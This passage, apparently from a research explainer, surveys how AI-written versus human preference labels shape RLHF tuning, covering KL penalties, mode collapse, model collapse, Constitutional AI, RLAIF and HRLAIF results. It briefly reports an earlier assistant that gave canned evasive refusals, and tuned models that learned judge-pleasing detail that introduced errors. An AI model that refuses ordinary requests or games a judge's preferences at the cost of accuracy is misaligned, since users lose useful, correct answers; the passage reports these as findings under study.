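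Some of that advantage may be deserved. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and clear writing is often easy to predict. Length could matter too, since later words in a long answer are easier to predict from the added context, and raters may find longer answers more helpful. The regressions account for correctness but not for clarity or length.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Zhang and colleagues present this as a fact about human annotators, but GPT-4 labeled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback. These comparisons also don't hold correctness constant, so they are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer test.

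α is probably larger for AI labels, since several of the judges that Wataoka and colleagues studied favored predictable text more strongly than people did. At β = 0.5, doubling α from 0.25 to 0.5 would raise γ from 1.5 to 2. The formula also requires that the same text be predictable to both the judge and the reference model. This is most plausible when the two are related, though models trained on much the same text probably make many of the same predictions.

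### Getting rare answers back with a prompt

A tuned model may still give unusual answers if it is prompted differently. Zhang and colleagues propose asking for several answers at once, each with its probability, and call the method Verbalized Sampling. A request for one joke about coffee usually gets the model's most likely joke. When the request is for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely reply is a list, which can include jokes the model would hardly ever tell if asked for only one. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a plain request. It also recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

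The method's proof shows only that a list with the right answers and probabilities would reproduce the reference model's variety, not that a tuned model will write such a list. A test with the names of US states is more persuasive. Plain requests for a state mostly produced California and Texas. But the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the states, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text.

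The gains from Verbalized Sampling may not come from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with a simple prompt that asks for all the answers. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o reached a coverage score of 92.8% with the simple prompt and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. With either prompt, a tuned model can give many answers that someone who asks a question once won't see.

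### When few models write the candidate answers

Labelers can only choose among answers that have been generated. Suppose the reference model writes a limerick for 1% of requests for a poem about a goldfish, and nine in ten readers would prefer the limerick to its usual poem. With β = 0.5, training on accurate labels would multiply the odds of a limerick by 9² = 81 and raise its share from 1% to 45%.

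Limericks may be too rare to appear in the labeled pairs. If the reference model writes two answers per prompt, about 2% of prompts get at least one limerick, and with eight answers, about 8% do. If no labeled pair contains a limerick, the reward model's score for limericks depends on what it learned from other answers. Their share stays at 1% if it scores them the same as the usual poem, but falls to about 0.14% if it scores them one point lower.

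Shared habits are just as hard to correct. If every candidate answer opens with the same cheerful sentence, that sentence contributes equally to both rewards in a comparison and cancels out of their difference, so the comparison can't show whether readers like it.

Delta learning has a different problem because the larger Qwen model's answer wins every pair. The labels favor whatever consistently distinguishes that model's answers from the smaller model's, including layout and frequent phrases that have nothing to do with quality. A policy tuned on these pairs can learn the larger model's style along with its accuracy.

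*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, lists several remedies for this stage. Developers can use Verbalized Sampling to generate more varied candidates, and DivPO to keep rare, high-quality answers when selecting training pairs. DivPO would help with limericks only if the reference model had already written some, so a developer might need both methods.

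### What tuning does even with perfect labels

In the goldfish example, the human labels were accurate, so it was β that turned a 60/40 preference into a 69/31 split of answers. At β = 1 the tuned model would have matched the readers' preference, and at β = 0.1 it would have written the funny poem 98% of the time. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a preference of 51 to 49 would then be enough to eliminate the minority's choice.

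Setting β to 1 reproduces the readers' preferences only if the reference model was equally likely to write either poem. Suppose it wrote the sad poem 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Readers favor the funny poem by 1.5 to 1, so the tuned model's odds of writing the sad one are 9 divided by 1.5, or 6 to 1. It then writes the sad poem 86% of the time, although most readers prefer the funny one. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which minority preferences have practically no effect on the tuned model's answers. A lopsided reference model can also outweigh the majority's preference, as it does here.

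Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsidedness in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and computed how the reference model divided its probability between them. The split was usually close to 100/0, while the preferences of a reward model trained on human labels were much more even. They suspect that differences in answer length cause the lopsided splits, because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one.

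That explanation also limits what the test can show about opinions. Two paraphrases of the same view can differ in probability by a factor of thousands, and a user would hardly care which one the model chose. To find out whether a view has disappeared, a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that express it.

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the penalty for diverging from the reference model with a bonus for spreading probability widely. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward, so two answers with a reward gap of ln 1.5 appear in the ratio 60 to 40. If the bonus applied to every possible text, it would also spread probability over an immense amount of gibberish. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply it only to answers that are reasonably likely under the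 reference model, and penalize divergence from that model on the rest.

In tests at β = 1, preference matching reduced the divergence between the tuned model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the closer match didn't bring more variety by the paper's own measure, entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more widely. At β = 0.1, the Llama model's entropy was 0.82 to 0.90 with preference matching and 0.92 with the standard penalty. Its answers also grew from an average of 131 tokens to between 207 and 256.

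Preference matching also depends on the reward model being right. If AI labels give the funny poem a 95% win rate, a perfectly matched policy will write it 95% of the time. That is better than 99.7%, but still far from the readers' 60%.

### Is the penalty to blame?

Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty because it carries over the reference model's preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse, in which a model settles on a few answers, to the goal of maximizing average reward. It treats the penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully. The ratio at the start of this section contains both effects. Raising β weakens the exponential factor, which helps when a small reward gap has become a huge difference in probability. It doesn't change the reference ratio, so it can't help a good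 answer that the reference model rarely gives.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When two answers have equal rewards, changing β doesn't affect their relative probabilities. At the low values of β common in practice, even a small reward gap gives one answer nearly all the probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but unlikely answers until all the good answers have the same probability in the exact solution. For the three coffee jokes, this means adding β · ln(50/30) to the reward of the 30% joke and β · ln(50/20) to that of the 20% joke, so that the tuned model produces each joke a third of the time. In the notation for typicality bias, the correction sets α to −β, which makes γ zero. The correction needs a reliable way to tell which answers are good, because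 otherwise it would also make unlikely bad answers more common.

Some papers treat the penalty as a guarantee against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the exact solution gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but that probability can still be very small, as with the sad goldfish poem's share of 0.3%.

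Actual training can also narrow a model more than the exact solution does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test with eight small starting models. The rewards distinguished only valid answers from invalid ones, so the exact solution would keep the valid answers in their original proportions. At β = 0.02, 99.6% of the tuned models' answers were valid, but their average entropy was only 0.23, where zero means always giving the same answer.

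In these models, each token depended only on the one before it, so they could only approximate the exact solution. The form of KL divergence in the tuning objective heavily penalizes a policy for giving answers that the exact solution makes very unlikely, but hardly penalizes it for omitting good ones. A limited model can therefore score well on this objective by repeating a few safe answers. Large language models are far more flexible, so the effect may be much weaker in them.

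### Repeated rounds

Developers often tune a model in several rounds. Suppose each round starts from the previous round's model, uses it as the new reference model, and tunes it on fresh labels. Suppose also that all answers are equally good, α and β stay the same, and every round reaches its exact solution.

If one fixed judge supplies the labels, and it assigns text the same probabilities as the original model, each round multiplies the policy by the same factor, π₀^(α/β). After t rounds, the original model's probabilities are raised to the power 1 + t(γ − 1). If each round's model judges its own answers instead, the range of text it favors as a judge narrows along with its output. Each round then raises the current probabilities to the power γ, so after t rounds the exponent on the original probabilities is γ^t.

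| Coffee jokes at γ = 2 | Exponent | Shares of the three jokes | Chance that two users hear the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 38% |
| One round | 2 | 66 / 24 / 11 | 50% |
| Two rounds, fixed judge | 3 | 78 / 17 / 5 | 64% |
| Two rounds, self-judging | 4 | 87 / 11 / 2 | 76% |

The difference grows quickly. After five rounds, the exponent is 6 with a fixed judge and 32 with self-judging. By then, the most common joke has a 95% share with the fixed judge, while self-judging has almost eliminated the other two jokes.

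Repeated training also exaggerates preferences that have nothing to do with typicality. If the reward stays fixed and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, t rounds have the same effect as a single round with β divided by t. With accurate 60/40 labels and β = 0.5, one round produces a 69/31 split and two produce 84/16.

If every round keeps the original reference model, a fixed judge leads to the same policy each time, with an exponent of γ. If the model judges its own answers, each round multiplies the previous exponent by γ − 1 and then adds 1. At γ = 1.5, the exponent rises from 1.5 to 1.75 and levels off at 2, whereas updating the reference model would take it to 7.6 after five rounds. At γ = 2 or more, the exponent keeps growing even with the original reference model.

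### Why adding data differs from replacing it

The best-known theory of repeated training on AI output concerns text, not preference labels. It describes model collapse, in which each model in a series learns from text that the previous one wrote, and the models get steadily worse. Rare material is especially likely to be lost. If 1% of a model's stories mention a lighthouse, a sample of 100 stories has a 37% chance of including no lighthouse, and a model trained only on that sample would have no examples of one to learn from.

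The same loss occurs in a simple statistical model with no bias. If we draw a sample from a bell curve, estimate its mean and variance, draw a new sample from the estimated curve, and repeat, each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one. The variance still shrinks toward zero in the long run, because equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. For example, a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves only 75% of the original variance.

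Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether this happens when the original data stay in the training set. They trained small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Error on held-out stories rose when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

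Accumulating data also means training on more of it, so the researchers ran a version in which the purely synthetic collection grew just as fast. Error still rose, though more slowly, which suggests that the original stories made a difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed starting point but can't show whether human text has some special benefit.

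In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose with accumulation, but much more slowly. The models continued to vary broad features such as gender but stopped generating details such as glasses.

The mathematics is clearest for simple linear models. Suppose the first round of training adds one unit of error. If each new dataset replaces the last, every later round adds another unit, for a total of ten after ten rounds. If the data accumulate, the new batch in round i is only 1/i of the total. Random errors in it shift the fitted model by about 1/i as much, and squaring that gives an added error of 1/i². The total is 1.55 after ten rounds and can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, the limit named in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). If the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, round i adds 1/i, and the total reaches 2.9 after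 ten rounds and keeps growing without limit.

### How far this carries over to labels

Accumulation works in these models because the errors in each batch are random, but an AI judge's bias is not. Suppose a developer starts with one batch of human labels that favor the funny poem 60/40, then adds equally large batches of AI labels that favor it 95/5, each time tuning the original model on all the labels at β = 0.5. After one AI batch, the pooled labels favor the funny poem 77.5% of the time, and the tuned model writes it 92% of the time. After nine AI batches, when the original human labels remain but make up only a tenth of the data, the figures are 91.5% and 99.1%.

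Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study a closer parallel to preference labels in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. They began with the case of hospitals and banks that can't share their records and must check synthetic data against their own narrow samples. In their mathematical model, each round generates new examples from a bell curve, keeps only those nearest a preferred target, and adds them to everything collected so far. They prove that the average moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, even though the original data stay in the collection. Without the selection, accumulating data would have preserved most of the variance.

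Qiao and colleagues note that their selection rule also describes methods that generate many answers and keep the ones nearest a preferred ideal. The rule only partly matches preference tuning. It has a single target, which fits one AI judge with fixed preferences better than a group of readers who like different things. It also assumes that selection continues forever, while developers run a limited number of rounds. The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then slowly, so the proof alone doesn't show how much variety three rounds would remove.

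Training on examples need not narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, for models and for people. Before further training, answers from three of the four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as those from respondents to large social surveys. After training on enough of the respondents' answers, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than the human solutions had, and training reduced it toward the human level.

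The models in that study learned to imitate answers that already had the right amount of variety. Preference tuning instead aims for the exact solution π*, and more labels only help the model approach it. If β = 0.5 and AI labels favor the funny goldfish poem 95% of the time, unlimited labels would bring the model ever closer to writing that poem 99.7% of the time.

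## What comparisons of AI and human feedback found

In a real experiment, unlike in the goldfish examples, nobody knows the readers' preferences in advance, so researchers tune one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then ask people which model's answers they prefer. AI labels have done well in this test, sometimes better than human ones. The strength of this evidence depends on what else differed between the two models and what question the evaluators answered.

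### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used AI preference labels to train a harmless assistant. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on crowd workers' labels, often answered sensitive questions with a canned refusal because the workers had rewarded these. The researchers wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests and explain why.

The first stage used no preference labels. The researchers gave harmful requests to a model tuned only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. They then told the model to criticize its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. In the new version, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model repeated this cycle four times per request, each time using a principle chosen at random from sixteen.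 Its criticisms were often inaccurate, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another language model chose between them using a principle that was again picked at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both, so 57% of the comparisons were labeled by AI. A language model also wrote most of the harmful requests (140,335), and people wrote the other 42,496.

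Crowd workers then held conversations in which two models answered every message, and they picked the better answer each time. The researchers used 10,274 comparisons of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness to compute Elo scores, chess-style ratings in which the gap between two models' scores predicts how often workers will prefer one over the other. Models tuned with AI harmlessness labels scored higher on harmlessness than equally helpful models tuned with human labels, and they were almost never evasive.

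Training for too long made the answers more alike. Over-trained models were sometimes too harsh with users, or added a stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts. At a low β, even a slight preference for such sentences in the labels could lead a model to add them this often.

Among other remedies, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage answers that were accusatory or overreacted. They also found that drawing on sixteen principles made the reward model more robust than using one principle for every label. Adding principles did not change the harmlessness scores. The researchers expected the added principles to make the model's behavior more varied, but they did not measure this.

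The other remedies adjusted the labels' confidence. Soft labels worked much better than single choices, but when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100%. Limiting them to between 20 and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40 and 60% helped more, so the researchers used the narrower range for their main results.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, lowering a label from 99% to 60% reduces the reward gap from 4.6 to 0.41. At β = 0.5, if the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the tuned model becomes 2.25 times as likely to give the better answer as the worse one, instead of about 9,800 times. A drawback of the limit is that labels of 65% and 99% both become 60%, so the data no longer show which preferences were strong.

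A limited label also doesn't record how people divide. An answer that every reader would reject gets the same 40% as one that appeals to a large minority. The researchers found the unlimited soft labels reasonably well calibrated on 438 test questions, but Anthropic's staff had decided the right answers, so the test didn't compare the labels with the votes of many readers.

### Why Constitutional AI doesn't isolate the label source

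The two groups of models differed in more than their labels. The models with AI labels were fine-tuned on the rewritten answers before reinforcement learning, while the models with human labels had only been pretrained. The labeled pairs also differed, because the AI judge compared answers from the fine-tuned model and the human labels for harmlessness came from an earlier project.

The instructions to crowd workers had also changed since that project. The earlier workers had only judged which answer was more harmful or more harmless, which probably rewarded evasion. The workers in the final test were told to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless. The models trained on human labels were therefore evaluated under a different standard from the one they had learned, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this lowered their scores.

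The experiment shows that written principles can replace human harmlessness labels and still produce a model that people rate highly, but it can't establish that AI labels would beat human labels collected under the same instructions.

Anthropic has since given written principles a larger role. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company released a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. The old constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one explains at length the reasons for its values. Anthropic says that it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to produce synthetic training data, including conversations, answers and rankings of possible answers, which Anthropic can use to train later versions. The announcement gives no figures for human preference data, so we can't tell from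 it how much of the labeling people still do.

### Google's direct comparison

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI labels on the same pairs of responses. They trained one set of reward models on the original human labels and another on labels from the large version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They then used each reward model to tune the extra-small version of PaLM 2. The pairs came from about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, with more than 40,000 pairs for each.

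For summaries and helpfulness, human evaluators ranked answers from both tuned models and from the baseline, which was the same small model before reinforcement learning. The tuned models' summaries averaged over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. Evaluators can prefer an answer just because it is longer, so the researchers also estimated what the win rates would have been if the answers had been the same length.

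| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Human and AI labels performed about equally well. On summaries, length accounted for more than half of the lead over the baseline, and its effect was about the same for both kinds of label. The figures corrected for length are approximate because they rely on a simple statistical model of how length affects preference. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement after this correction.

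Evaluators judged the harmlessness of each answer separately. They rated 88% of answers as harmless for the model trained with AI labels, 76% for the model trained with human labels, and 64% for the baseline.

The AI and human setups differed in more than the source of the labels. The AI labels were soft and the human labels were single choices, which may have helped the AI side. For summaries, the two reward models started from different versions of the small model. A language model helped select the final version of each tuned model, which could favor answers that suit an AI judge. None of these differences seems large enough to hide a big advantage for human labels, but any of them could matter when the result is a tie.

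The harmlessness result is puzzling because the reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately. On held-out human labels for harmlessness, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the reward model trained on human labels. The gap was wider for helpfulness, at 67.8% against 76.0%, yet the models tuned with these two reward models tied on helpfulness.

The quality of the human labels may explain part of this. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time. A reward model that copies such labels also copies their errors, so one that matches them less closely can agree better with a new group of evaluators about what is harmless. The harmless rate also doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score close to 100%.

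### What the agreement rate predicts

The judge's agreement with human labels on pairs of summaries rose with its size, from 62.7% for the extra-small PaLM 2 to 73.8% for the small version and 78.0% for the large one. People agree with one another on 73 to 77% of such pairs, but the large model's higher rate doesn't show that it judges better than a person, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the original annotators felt confident, and these are presumably easier. On the conversations, which they didn't filter this way, the judge's best agreement rates were 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

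Two of their experiments seem to conflict on how much a judge's agreement with people matters. In one, the extra-small model labeled the summaries. It agreed with people 15 points less often than the large model did, but the model tuned on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 71% with the large model's labels. In the other, better instructions raised the large judge's agreement by only two points, from 76.1% to 78.0%, but evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time.

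These results may be compatible, because the agreement rate counts noise and bias equally even though they affect the reward model differently. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the extra-small model chose the same position in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the large model. Averaging the two orders pulls such labels toward 50%, where they have little effect on the reward model, so many of the small judge's errors were fairly harmless. Changing the instructions, however, can alter what the judge looks for in every pair, and that bias doesn't average out.

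Chance could also explain some of the conflict, because each experiment compared only two tuned models. The same labeling method beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main test and 67% in the test of instructions, so differences of a few points between separate evaluations mean little.

Asking the judge repeatedly and averaging its labels did not help. With sixteen explanations sampled per pair at the highest randomness setting the researchers tried, agreement fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. They suspect that random sampling produced worse explanations.

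### Combining the labels, and their cost

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels together. The resulting model beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model that used human labels alone, and won 48% of direct comparisons with that model. Neither difference was statistically significant. After correction for length, the win rates over the baseline were 61% for the combined labels and 67% for human labels alone.

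AI labels thus added nothing measurable to a large human dataset. With tens of thousands of human labels, most of the noise had probably already averaged out, leaving little for extra labels to fix. The result may not apply to a developer with only a few hundred human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, tuning on AI labels first and human labels afterward, or collecting far more AI labels than human ones.

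The main argument for AI labels in this study is therefore their lower cost. To label a pair of summaries, the judge read about 830 tokens and wrote a 61-token explanation, once for each order of the summaries. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, the two passes cost $0.06. A person would read about 304 words, which cost $0.67 at the rates of Google's annotation service. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge. Model prices have since fallen, as Lambert's more recent estimate indicates.

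Cheap labels also let researchers replace people with models when testing tuning methods. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) does this by prompting language models to simulate human annotators. One model's labels vary much less than a crowd's, so the simulation adds random errors to the model's labels.

The added errors can match how often people disagree overall, but not which comparisons they disagree on. Suppose a judge prefers the funny goldfish poem 95% of the time, and the simulation flips a quarter of its labels. The funny poem then wins 72.5% of comparisons, which is closer to the readers' 60%. But an answer that every reader prefers would win only 75% of its comparisons, even if the judge always preferred it too, so a unanimous preference would look almost the same as a contested one.

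### Do the gains come from a stronger model?

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) objected that the popular recipes of the time may have shown large gains only because their baselines were weak. In those recipes, a model first learned to imitate example answers, which often came from GPT-3.5, and then learned from preference labels by GPT-4, a stronger model. Any improvement in the second step might come from GPT-4's greater ability and have little to do with preference labels as such.

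The researchers kept the prompts the same and varied the source of the example answers. In the standard version, they fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they paired an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model, had GPT-4 label the pair, and applied DPO. In the alternative, they fine-tuned the base model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and used no preference labels.

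For most base models, AI preference labels raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers did at least as well for every base model. The result was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. And when a model had already been fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers, adding GPT-4's preference labels did not significantly improve it.

The model that labeled the training pairs also judged the results on 805 instructions. Plain fine-tuning succeeded even though this judge should have favored the models tuned on its labels. However, the fine-tuned models had copied the judge's own answers, so self-preference and preference leakage could have raised their scores too. Because no people judged the results, the experiment can't settle which method people would prefer.

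Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, which is why developers collect human comparisons. For a language model, writing an answer isn't much harder than comparing two, and it may even cost less because the model must process both answers to compare them.

The objection applies in part to Google's study. Its baseline summarization model was trained on summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts, and evaluators preferred the summaries from the model tuned on AI labels to the users' summaries 79% of the time. A small model trained to imitate the large PaLM 2's summaries might have closed much of the gap without any preference labels, but the study didn't test this.

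Another of Google's results counts against a purely skeptical reading. Lee and colleagues tested a variant without a reward model, in which the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

score = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

A judge that gives a 7 a probability of 60% and an 8 a probability of 40% scores the answer 7.4, which the researchers rescaled to between −1 and 1. For helpfulness, the judge was the same model that tuning started from, so it was no stronger than the policy. The tuned model still beat its starting version 66% of the time. A model can evidently recognize some improvements that it doesn't reliably produce, although a judge that shares all the policy's habits is the least likely to correct them.

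### When people prefer a model that is wrong more often

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) evaluated each model by asking people which answer in each pair they preferred and whether each answer was satisfactory. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and effectively helpful. The test had 240 prompts in Chinese, with 20 in each of 12 categories.

Researchers at Tencent tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo and evaluated it at three stages of training. They also tested a version with improved labels.

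| Model | Satisfactory answers | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% (151 of 240) | n/a |
| AI labels, early in training | 62.5% (150) | 51.5% |
| AI labels, middle | 58.3% (140) | 58.1% |
| AI labels, late | 54.6% (131) | 54.4% |
| Improved AI labels, middle | 65.0% (156) | 56.9% |

Midway through training, people preferred the tuned model's answers to the starting model's but found fewer of them satisfactory. This may be because the tuned model tended to add detail, which improved answers that were already correct but introduced errors into others. When asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both models correctly answered $28.75, but people preferred the tuned model's answer because it showed the calculation. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the starting model supplied it, while the tuned model added a long commentary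 that described the poem inaccurately.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels had encouraged the habit, because it tended to give higher scores to detailed and stylish answers, whether or not they were correct. When people checked a sample of 500 pairs from each main category, they found that it had labeled 78% of pairs correctly for open questions, but only 56% for math and 48% for multiple-choice questions. Guessing would give 50%.

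To improve the labels, Li and colleagues gave the judge the known solutions to the math and multiple-choice questions. The judge checked each final answer against the solution, and a correct answer automatically beat an incorrect one. If both answers were correct, the judge compared their reasoning, and if both were incorrect, it recorded no preference. The share of correct labels rose to 80% for math and 82% for multiple-choice questions. The cost of labeling nine answers to a prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Three annotators would have charged ¥6.3 per pair, or about ¥227 for the 36 pairs that nine answers make.

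The drop of eleven satisfactory answers out of 240 and the five-answer gain with the improved labels could both be due to chance. Standard tests of knowledge, coding and math give firmer evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score on four such tests had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with the basic labels and had not changed with the improved ones. With longer training, scores fell in both versions. The improved math labels did not lead to better math answers, since people were satisfied with a quarter of the math answers from the starting model and from each tuned version.

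The experiment had no version with human labels, so it doesn't show that people would have been better labelers. The evaluators favored the model that gave fewer satisfactory answers, so their labels might have rewarded some of the same habits. GPT-3.5 Turbo is far behind current models, which probably make fewer mistakes on multiple-choice questions. A better judge would reduce these errors, though it could still favor detail where there is no known solution to check.

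*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that the ratings of two answers disagreed with the ranking between them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI judges. The choice between ratings and rankings also had a large effect on how well tuned models did in evaluation. Human and AI labels that do equally well with one form of question might therefore differ with another.

### What win rates miss about variety

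An evaluator usually sees one answer from each model per prompt, so a win rate doesn't measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The Google comparison could have ended in the same tie even if training on one kind of label had made the model's summaries of a given post nearly identical.

Reading many answers side by side can reveal repetition that isn't reflected in the scores. Lee and colleagues noticed that several summaries from the model trained on AI labels ended with "How do I get over this?", although that question wasn't in the original posts. In a blind test on 70 examples, evaluators scored summaries from this model and the one trained on human labels for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference.

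Win rates can even reward a loss of variety. Suppose two models write goldfish poems, and 60% of readers prefer funny ones. Model A writes a funny poem with probability a, and model B does so with probability b. Each reader sees one poem from each model and picks at random if both are funny or both are sad. Model A's win rate is then

0.5 + (a − b) × (0.6 − 0.5)

At β = 0.5, the model tuned on an overconfident judge's labels wrote the funny poem 99.7% of the time, compared with 69% for the model tuned on accurate human labels. The first model would beat the second in 53% of comparisons, even though it has almost stopped writing the poem that 40% of readers prefer. If three readers voted on each pair, its win rate would rise to about 54.5%.

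A test with 240 prompts would probably miss a three-point lead, and a test large enough to detect it would favor the narrower model. Choosing β by win rate also favors narrower models. With accurate human labels, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the share of funny poems from 69% to 98%, and the model with the lower β beats the other 53% of the time. A developer who relies on win rate will therefore keep lowering β as long as the reward model is accurate.

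## What has been measured about variety

Win rates don't measure variety, so researchers have to measure it separately, usually before and after a stage of training. If the answers become more alike, the cause could be the labels, the candidate answers in the pairs, or the optimizer (the procedure that turns labels into a policy). An experiment isolates the effect of AI labels only if it changes the labels and keeps the other two fixed.

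### Narrowing with human labels

The best-known measurement comes from models trained on human labels. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of getting LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts. The first was to fine-tune the model on example summaries. The other two started from that fine-tuned model and used a reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons by hired annotators. The second method trained the fine-tuned model further with ordinary reinforcement learning. The third, best-of-16, left the fine-tuned model unchanged, had it write sixteen summaries, and kept the one with the highest reward.

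To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After reinforcement learning, the model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than those of the fine-tuned model. There was no meaningful difference on a measure that uses a classifier to detect contradictions between answers. Summaries of different posts became only slightly more alike.

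Best-of-16 used the same reward model, yet its summaries of different posts were about as varied as the fine-tuned model's, or more so. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety across posts. But the two methods also differ in how much they can change a summary's probability. Best-of-16 can make a summary at most sixteen times as likely as before. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05 for reinforcement learning, and the exact solution at that value multiplies the odds of one summary over another by about 485 million if its reward is one point higher.

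Kirk and colleagues also tried values of β from 0.01 to 1. In the exact solution, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the fine-tuned model, which should preserve variety. In the experiment, however, larger values led to less variety among summaries of the same post, and the summaries were generally worse. The paper doesn't offer a theoretical explanation. Training at a high β may have ended far from the exact solution. If so, a developer can't rely on β alone to restore variety.

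For a second task, following instructions, the researchers used models released with AlpacaFarm. These models had learned from human preference labels, although AlpacaFarm is best known for simulating annotators. GPT-4 only judged the quality of the finished models' answers. In initial tests, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety between the fine-tuned model and the RLHF model. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the measures work best on answers of about a sentence and these answers were much longer, especially after RLHF.

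Human labels therefore don't prevent narrowing. The experiment can't show whether AI labels would have caused more of it, because it had none.

Changing the optimizer can increase variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a modified form of RLHF produced stories with more varied wording and meaning than the standard form did. GPT-4 also gave the modified models higher scores on general test conversations, so the added variety didn't obviously reduce quality.

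### Olmo 3, stage by stage

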